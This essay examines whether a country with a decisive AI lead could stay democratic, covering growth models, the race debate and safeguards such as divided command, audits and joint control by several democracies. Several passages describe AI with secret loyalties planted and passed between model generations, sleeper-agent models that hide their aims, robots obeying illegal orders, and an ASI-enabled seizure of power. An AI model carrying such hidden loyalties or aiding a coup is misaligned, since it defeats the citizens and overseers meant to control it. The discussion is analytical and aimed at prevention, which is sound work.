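Here *k* is a constant, and the growth rate at any moment is *k* times the current size of the economy, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another. By the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller one has not quite doubled, and the leader is eleven times as large. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

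The simple model leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow like one large economy, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is twice the world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

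The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, and keep out spies and hackers. Davidson expects most of the new factories to be outside the United States, even if they run on American AI, because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are there. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. Most economists, however, do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

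Americans might well refuse to make that effort, because it would mean shutting out other democracies and making everyone, including themselves, poorer for a time. Davidson thinks one way it could happen is for a small group to stage a coup and then try to dominate the world. Democracy would then fail before the country became supreme, and its failure would help cause that supremacy, reversing the order of events in Sallust.

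Davidson also imagines a hundred equal players, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He argues that a government could prevent its own country from splitting up like this. Preventing a split would not, however, protect citizens from the people who run the government.

A model by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead fades and when it grows. It tracks how far a leading bloc is ahead of a follower in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. Copying narrows these gaps. Experience from using AI widens them, and so do profits that the leader spends on more hardware. When hardware is plentiful, the leader can pull away if

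*learning from use × extra use that better AI brings > speed of copying × speed of catching up in use*

If copying and catching up each close the gap at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the lead grows when both effects on the left exceed 0.2. This can happen even if AI never improves itself.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap kept growing but was still far from domination after twenty years, when the leader was on average only 30 percent richer.

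These shares depend heavily on Sytsma's choice of inputs. Sytsma drew the parameter that sets whether a technical lead feeds on itself evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5. Any value above zero makes the lead grow, and five eighths of the range is above zero, so most of the simulations had to end in divergence. These self-feeding cases produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The timing results are more useful. If a follower waited until the leader was five times richer, even the strongest set of restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of the self-feeding cases. The same restrictions prevented one in 93 percent of the other cases, where the lead came from accumulated experience and hardware.

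Sytsma's main model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and Davidson's argument depends on something close to that. Under this assumption, the country that wins the lead would no longer need its citizens' labour, so the bargain between rulers and citizens would weaken just as foreign rivals fell behind. Rome, by contrast, still needed soldiers long after it had beaten its rivals.

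Nobody had a decisive AI lead in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The lag was longer in hacking, where Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a hacking lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

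These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best system private might be further ahead than measured. A gap of a few months would also matter much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

### The case for a democratic winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, before China did. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable its missiles and submarines.

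Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this way of thinking the dominance doctrine, and note that it is unclear whether the winning state would stay stable at home. Aschenbrenner himself feared a dictator whose robot soldiers and police obeyed him perfectly, so that neither a coup nor a revolt could remove him. He admitted that anyone would find it hard "to resist the terrible temptation to use this power", and hoped that Americans could rely on the wisdom of the framers of their Constitution. But the framers relied on rival officeholders to obstruct one another, which they could hardly do if one of them commanded all the robot soldiers and police.

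Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by a leading AI company, makes the more limited case that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American models. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

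Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which gives it a commercial interest in this policy but does not make its argument wrong. Its main political argument is that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. That is probably true, but it applies to any government, since a democracy's police and soldiers can also refuse orders. Anthropic lists political stability during the economic transition as one of four areas in which countries compete, but focuses on the other three.

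In Stanford Engineering's podcast interview *The future of emerging technologies*, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice expects some things to go wrong with AI and would rather they went wrong in a democracy with congressional hearings and investigative reporters. She thinks China would hide its failures, as she says it did with COVID. According to Funds Society, she repeated the argument to financial executives in 2026 and called for minimal regulation.

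American history gives Rice's argument some support, since hearings and newspapers exposed the CIA's plots and the warrantless wiretaps, though only years later. Hearings also help only if Congress can still act on what it learns. Congress could use them to correct a faulty product or a reckless military programme, but they would come too late if the mistake had let one person take control of the government.

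Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Rice all believe that an authoritarian winner would be worse than a democratic one, and they are very likely right. An American president would still have to overcome free elections and independent courts, which the ruler of an autocracy would not face. Even a modest chance that those checks would hold is better than having none. But this comparison cannot show that a democracy should race, because it leaves out the possibility that neither country builds the system.

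### The argument that winning would end democracy

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions used to justify a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), but argue that they are reasons not to race. For ASI to give a decisive military advantage, they say, it would have to arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. They argue that if a system can stop China or Russia from retaliating, the people who control it will also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

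The danger to democracy at home depends largely on what the foreign advantage consists of. A system that designs weapons, breaks into computers and directs robots would be as useful against the Pentagon as against a foreign army. A missile shield might make a country just as safe from its rivals, but it would not help anyone arrest political opponents at home. Davidson's economic route is somewhere in between. Being richer than other countries gives a government no extra power over its own people, though the robots that produced the wealth might.

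Katzke and Futerman expect very few people to control the first ASI: a single company, project leader or part of the security establishment. A race makes this more likely because the winner has to work quickly and in secret. This part of the argument depends more on how projects are organised than on the technology, so governments and companies have some choice, though they may not use it well. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

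It is unclear whether courts and assemblies could resist someone who controlled a decisive AI lead. The online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the project decides to seize power. The ASI defeats any soldiers the president sends to capture the data centres. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over the system, DARPA refuses, and Congress has even less power than the president to force it. Democracy would then survive only if the head of the project allowed it to. According to the essay, this might not happen if AI improved slowly and spread widely, so that no new system could overpower all the older ones together, or if the ASI itself refused to violate people's liberties.

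Congress and the courts have never had armies, though, and Truman still returned the steel mills in 1952 when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Court orders work because officials expect that if they defy one, colleagues will disobey them or prosecutors will charge them later. So the DARPA example is convincing only if AI has already replaced most of these people, or if the head of the project can frighten them into obedience.

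A commenter on the essay objects that dozens of serious developers are competing in several countries, which looks more like a messy balance than a monopoly. The short gaps between models support this. But a Chinese company a few months behind cannot help an American court. Democracy at home depends on whether other Americans have comparable systems, and in October 2026 they did. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports scores of 58 for Anthropic's best model and 53 for those of OpenAI and Google on one widely used index. A government that merged these companies into a single project to beat China would remove that protection. According to the essay, a government would probably take the first ASI from a private company on a pretext of national security.

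The same commenter points out that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable government. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let one country run the whole world, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone could use AI to seize power at home. The United States was trying to build governments in places where it had few reliable officials and could always leave, while someone who seizes power at home takes over a working tax system and police force. The Thirty had those advantages at Athens and still failed because they had too few supporters. Robots could make up for that shortage, so the commenter's argument is strongest if AI can win battles but cannot yet patrol streets or run offices.

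Two commenters point out that insiders might also leak information about an ASI project, sabotage it or quit, and that its data centres need electricity and staff from the surrounding country. These are real limits, and probably the strongest ones for now, but they would weaken as AI took over the work of the insiders and the electricity workers.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows what is at stake in the choice to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If both outcomes are equally disastrous, it builds. The example leaves out the danger to democracy at home. If that counts as equally bad, the decision changes once the chance that a controlled system ends self-government rises above 11 percent:

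*0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20*

If the United States put the chance of a Chinese artificial superintelligence at 50 percent, the threshold would be 44 percent. Nobody can measure either probability, so people who agree that an authoritarian winner would be worse can still disagree about whether to race.

Katzke and Futerman think informed states would see these dangers and prefer mutual restraint, provided each could check that the other was complying. But their model treats a state as one actor with one set of interests. A president or project leader who expected to control the ASI might not regard the end of democracy as a loss, and could strongly influence whether the country raced.

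### Seizing power without many supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how someone could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three developments that could free a ruler from depending on soldiers, civil servants and workers. All three developments require AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy.

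One difference is that leaders might replace their staff with AI that is loyal only to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival country is rising. The robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so they sometimes obey illegal orders. Robots would not need reasons of their own to do this, unlike Sulla's soldiers, who marched on Rome for reasons such as the hope of plunder.

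AI might also have secret loyalties. A company head who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until the army bought the systems and put them in charge of weapons. Researchers have already built models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Human conspiracies tend to leak as they recruit more people, but a hidden loyalty could spread to millions of copies without anyone else learning of it. None of the eight historical cases involved anything similar.

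Forethought also worries that a few insiders might have sole access to the most capable AI systems. They would not need AI inside the government or the army at the start, because they could use their own systems to design new weapons, hack the army's robots or plan a more ordinary seizure of power. They might also need to control only a small part of the army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out.

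A country does not have to dominate its rivals for any of this to happen. The plotters need an advantage over their own institutions, which they could have even if their country were only level with China. Rivalry might even increase the risk, because in Forethought's scenario fear of falling behind persuades officials to buy robots before anyone has settled whom the robots should obey. Hamilton expected frightened countries to make this kind of mistake. Supremacy would matter more after a coup, because no foreign government could take advantage of the confusion or support the opposition. Forethought thinks the new ruler might go on to control the rest of the world.

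### AI beside legions, fleets and nuclear weapons

| | Legions | Athenian fleet | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at home | Could occupy the capital | Limited, though the crews had political influence | Almost none | Surveillance and administration, and policing with robots |
| People who must cooperate | Thousands of soldiers | About 30,000 men for 150 triremes | Few to order an attack, many to build and maintain the weapons | Possibly a handful, after automation |
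| Speed | 34 years from beating Carthage to beating Macedon | About 12 years from the alliance to Eurymedon | Monopoly for four years, without dominance | Perhaps a few years, if AI speeds up its own development |
| Spread | Rival Roman generals had legions too | Persia paid for a Spartan navy | Nine states have them | Open models follow within months |

AI resembles Rome's legions much more than the atomic bomb in how a government could use it at home. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore a poor reason to be confident that a republic with a decisive AI lead would stay democratic. A government could use AI to read messages and identify opponents well before it had any robots. It would still need human police to make the arrests, but fewer of them would need to know the reason for the arrests.

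AI weapons might require the cooperation of far fewer people than any older weapon did. Athenian commanders needed their rowers' consent and Sulla needed his soldiers', but a general with automated weapons would not have to win over any troops, and officers who opposed him would have none to lead against him. If automation were incomplete and a robot army still needed thousands of mechanics, they might have some of the influence the rowers had.

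Speed matters because the checks on power work slowly. The Roman Senate had decades to deal with land and veterans, and Congress took 23 years to limit presidential wars. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a court case or a congressional election, held every two years, might still come in time to check an open seizure of power, but a secret programme could be finished before anyone outside it knew enough to object.

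AI spreads faster than any of the older weapons did, which makes a lasting lead less likely. But a model is of little use without the chips to run it. Two countries or companies could have the same model while one ran fifty times as many copies. By the Huawei estimate, the gap in chips between China and the United States was growing even while the best open models stayed a few months behind. The spread of AI also creates dangers. Epoch AI found that an open model, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If many small groups can do this sort of damage, voters may accept emergency powers even in a country that no state can threaten.

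### Which lessons carry over

The Roman Republic was in trouble once its soldiers looked to their generals instead of the state. AI poses almost the same danger because somebody decides whose orders it obeys, even though it doesn't need land from a commander as Roman soldiers did. Montesquieu blamed the soldiers' change of loyalty on long service abroad. That cause does not apply to AI, because a company could train a disloyal system at home.

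American nuclear weapons passed from civilian to military custody through many small decisions. Control of military AI could shift in the same way, from a mix of engineers, lawyers and officers to whoever needed the fastest response.

Fear of a rival would probably harm democracy most before victory. Gibler's evidence that threats concentrate power comes from disputes over land. A race for ASI is a different kind of threat, but it could have the same effect if voters believed that losing would put their country at China's mercy. Gibler's theory predicts that checks on the leader return once the danger has passed. That could take years even with an ordinary army, and might never happen if the leader had automated the government by then.

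Sallust's and Polybius's accounts of slow moral decline are much less useful here. Even if they were right about Rome, a lead that arrived in a few years would leave no time for a generation to grow up rich and lazy. But supremacy also let Romans fight among themselves without fear of invasion. A faction in a country with a decisive AI lead would have the same freedom, unless its opponents controlled part of the AI.

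The finding that rich, long-established democracies almost never break down is the hardest to apply to a country with a decisive AI lead. It comes from countries whose governments depended on educated workers, taxpayers and human soldiers, and that dependence may be part of why they were stable.

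## What could keep a country with a decisive AI lead democratic

If a government no longer needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, something else would have to keep it within the law. Some proposals would have institutions inside the country divide control of the strongest AI systems, inspect the systems for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse unlawful orders. Others would give several democracies joint control of the leading AI project, so that the other governments could object if one member's courts and voters no longer could.

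### Dividing control of the strongest systems

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that no single person should command enough military AI to take over a state. One way is to keep the existing chain of command, so that each junior officer directs a small group of autonomous weapons and a general can move a large force only through those officers. Another is to let a large force act as a unit only on orders that several senior officials have approved and a court could veto. Both methods bring back some of the people automation removes, who could refuse an order. They also slow an army down, so commanders facing a faster enemy would want to drop them.

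The report also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's machines would not be enough for a coup. This works only if the suppliers use different AI. If three manufacturers relied on the same company's models to design and pilot their robots, whoever corrupted those models would control all three fleets. The United States has several companies with comparable models, but merging them into one national project would leave the army with a single source. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that such a merger would do more harm than good. The merged project could have formal checks, but they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

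Outside the army, Forethought would give Congress, auditors and members of every major party the same AI help with strategy that the president and company heads have. An opposition party could use it to find flaws in a questionable decree or work out what a rival was planning. Some abilities, such as designing weapons, are too dangerous to spread this widely, so Forethought would have several government bodies oversee them instead. Equal access to a model does not give equal power, because the president might have far more chips to run it on, and Congress would still need people or machines willing to carry out its decisions.

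### Audits and AI that refuses unlawful orders

An audit for hidden loyalties checks whether somebody has trained a model to pursue a secret aim. Forethought proposes letting independent auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that trained it, along with a record of every change. Companies would split development between teams, so that no executive could plant a loyalty alone, and would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. A later mismatch would reveal tampering with the finished model, but not a loyalty planted during training, because the company would have fingerprinted a model that was already corrupted.

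Audits would work worst against a company with a large lead. Its staff might know ways to hide an AI's loyalties that no auditor had heard of, and if auditors used the company's own AI in their search, that AI might itself be disloyal. A rival company of similar ability could probably inspect it better.

AI trained to refuse unlawful orders would stop a coup like Sulla's, because an army of such machines would have stayed at Nola instead of following him to Rome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company already trains its models on a document with a few absolute prohibitions, including one against helping anyone make biological weapons. A company could also write an absolute rule against helping with coups.

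Deciding what counts as unlawful is harder. If the AI tried to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person would gain enormous power. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could run the country, which they cannot do today partly because soldiers would ignore an absurd ruling. If it relied on its own reading of the law, somebody might find a loophole. Forethought does not choose between these approaches, and mainly recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible.

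A law-abiding AI would also be little help against a leader who changes the law first, as the Athenian plotters of 411 BC and Turkey's government did. One of the report's more speculative rules avoids this problem by banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens at all. Human soldiers would have to put down any rebellion, and they could refuse. But the rule would not stop a government from using AI to identify its opponents.

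### Amodei's limits on surveillance and propaganda

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers it entirely illegitimate for a government to use AI for mass surveillance of its own people or for mass propaganda. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists under close oversight, because democracies may need them. He mainly fears that a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to share the oversight.

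The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, but Amodei thinks it may not cover the surveillance that AI makes possible. The government could probably record every public conversation without violating the amendment. Until recently this hardly mattered, because nobody could have listened to so many recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support a new civil liberties law, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

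A statute limiting the government's use of AI would be easier to pass than a constitutional amendment, but a president with a loyal majority in Congress could get it repealed. An amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so it is hard to adopt and equally hard to undo. The executive could still violate either one in secret. President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretaps stayed secret until newspapers exposed them, and an AI surveillance programme would need fewer staff, so fewer people could leak it. A legal limit would probably work only if inspectors from outside the executive could see what the government's computers were doing.

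Amodei also suggests that AI companies, including his own, publicly promise not to stockpile weapons, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it, or turn their products into propaganda.

### What the United States had by December 2026

Many of the American safeguards in early December 2026 were promises or drafts. Under an accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines do not require anyone to look for hidden loyalties, though a company could ask its auditor to. Basu (2026)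 summed up part of the September deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

An executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Newsday (2026) reports that companies can decline to take part. The reviews give people outside the company an early look, but they are a weak check on a president who wants to misuse AI, because federal agencies answer to the president. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access.

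The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but has never clearly defined the phrase. In June a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement into law and define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals. The office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

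By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on it in early December. Even if the Senate committee's rules become law, they would mostly protect against a machine that acts without its commander. In a coup, the danger would come from the commander, and a requirement for human judgment does not limit how many machines one person may command.

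The United States had general constitutional limits on searches, a Pentagon rule on human judgment, and voluntary audits and reviews. The Senate committee's stricter weapons rules were not yet law. No government had put its leading AI companies under the joint control of several democracies.

### Joint control by several democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became in effect a world government. The project's board would decide what the AGI was trained to do. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, people outside the project might be unable to overrule the board. The note argues that this possibility strengthens the case for several governments to share control, because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It describes this conclusion as weakly held and leaves out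 many other considerations.

The note favors a coalition of democracies over a board of all countries, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept the latter. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern. Even in the countries most likely to join the coalition, 31 percent thought so. Members would have fixed votes, weighted so that small countries don't have too much power. If votes depended on population, a country might use AGI to create millions of digital citizens and outvote everyone else.

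Suppose five members have equal votes, and each has a 20 percent chance of turning authoritarian. (A yearly risk of 1.3 percent, roughly the average for modern democracies, adds up to that in seventeen years.) If each member's risk is independent of the others', the chance that at least three turn authoritarian is

*10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058*

or about 6 percent, less than a third of the risk of relying on one country.

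Democracies often get into trouble together, however. Suppose half of each member's risk comes from a shock that topples all five at once. The shock then has a 10 percent chance of happening. If it does not happen, each member still has an 11.1 percent chance of failing separately, which keeps its total risk at 20 percent. Three or more would fail separately only 1.15 percent of the time, so the chance of an authoritarian majority is

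*0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.110*

or about 11 percent. The table gives the chance that authoritarian governments could take decisions without any democracy's consent.

| Votes needed to decide | Independent risks | Half the risk from a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five equal members | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Four of five equal members | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| A majority, when one of the five holds most votes | 20% | 20% |

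Requiring four votes almost eliminates the independent risk but does little about the shared one. It also lets any two members block a decision, and if the risks are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two members are authoritarian. A block does little harm if the AI stays locked until the members agree to use it, but it could be disastrous if the AI keeps running until they agree to stop it.

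A joint project could also create a shared shock, because all five governments would rely on the same AI and one hidden loyalty could corrupt it for everyone. The protection also weakens over time. At 1.3 percent a year, each member's cumulative risk reaches 50 percent after about 53 years. The risk of an authoritarian majority is then also 50 percent, unless some members have recovered.

### When one member holds the votes or the data centres

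If one member of a coalition holds most of the votes, the others cannot stop it, so the coalition is only as safe as that member. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2026), is the most detailed plan so far and has this problem. It would give the United States 52 percent of the equity and votes in proportion, because MacAskill doubts the country would join for less. The other founders, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 percent. The United States could then settle ordinary questions alone, although V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy.

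For major decisions, such as what the AI is trained to value or when to deploy it, MacAskill would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The founders' consent would restrain the United States, which could otherwise reach two thirds of the votes by itself. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the equity, without voting rights, and if they bought all of it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. His draft treaty mentions only the two thirds of the votes, so the founders' rule would have to be added.

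Voting rights also offer little protection if one country holds all the data centres, since its police or soldiers could seize them and run the AI for their own government. MacAskill would put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founding countries, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. He concedes that the United States might not accept the switches.

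Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how a country can lose its say in shared decisions. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries. The United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But the main factories and laboratories were in the United States, and Congress cut off most sharing of nuclear information in 1946. Britain had no bomb of its own and no control over the American ones, so it had little choice but to give up its right of consent in 1948.

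### Whether sharing would cost the leader its lead

Joint control might slow the leading country until a rival caught up. MacAskill accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, but argues that the members would pool their money, talent and chip supplies, and could pay for training runs three or ten times larger than otherwise. A bigger lead would let them slow down at the most dangerous stage. He also points out that the United States could still make most decisions quickly by itself, but those decisions would then not be under joint control.

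However, pooling might not lengthen the lead. Forethought warned in a 2024 note on merging Western projects that China might respond by merging its own and speeding up. The members might also find it politically harder to pause after announcing a race.

The other objection is that involving more governments gives more people the chance to leak the technology. Five of MacAskill's proposed founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence, and dividing the encrypted model would prevent any one government from handing over a usable copy. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and an insider at the data centre might copy it then. According to the 2024 note, a single project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but would also attract more serious attacks.

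Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb's design, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British mission. But Americans there passed on secrets too, so keeping the British out would not have kept the project secret.

### Putting the checks in place in time

All these checks need to exist before anyone wins a decisive lead, because nobody could force the winner to accept them afterwards. For now, AI companies need engineers, and the United States needs foreign suppliers such as the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines. MacAskill thinks these suppliers could bargain for a share of control by threatening to withhold their products, though he admits such threats look very unlikely today. They would lose that leverage if AI could build the machines itself.

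But checks also look most burdensome during a race. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the White House's judgment in July 2025 that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and that the final version gave it 30 after the industry objected.

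The worry was reasonable, since a 90-day wait could have used up almost all of the best closed model's lead over open-weight models in December. But a company can train its next model while the government examines the last one, so the review would have delayed sales much more than research.

Checks that take little time are the easiest to adopt during a race. Fingerprinting a model or requiring two people to review its code is much faster than a three-month wait. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons why they might still help. A government cannot rewrite a contract without the supplier's agreement, and many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to want protection from one another. The point about contracts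 is doubtful, since a government that can take over a company does not need to negotiate with it. The last reason is better, but it will weaken as soon as one company or leader is clearly ahead.

Congress decided who would control the atomic bomb in 1946, after the war was over and three years before any rival had a bomb. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, Congress may have no such interval to act, because the winner of the AI race might be able to ignore Congress as soon as the race ends.
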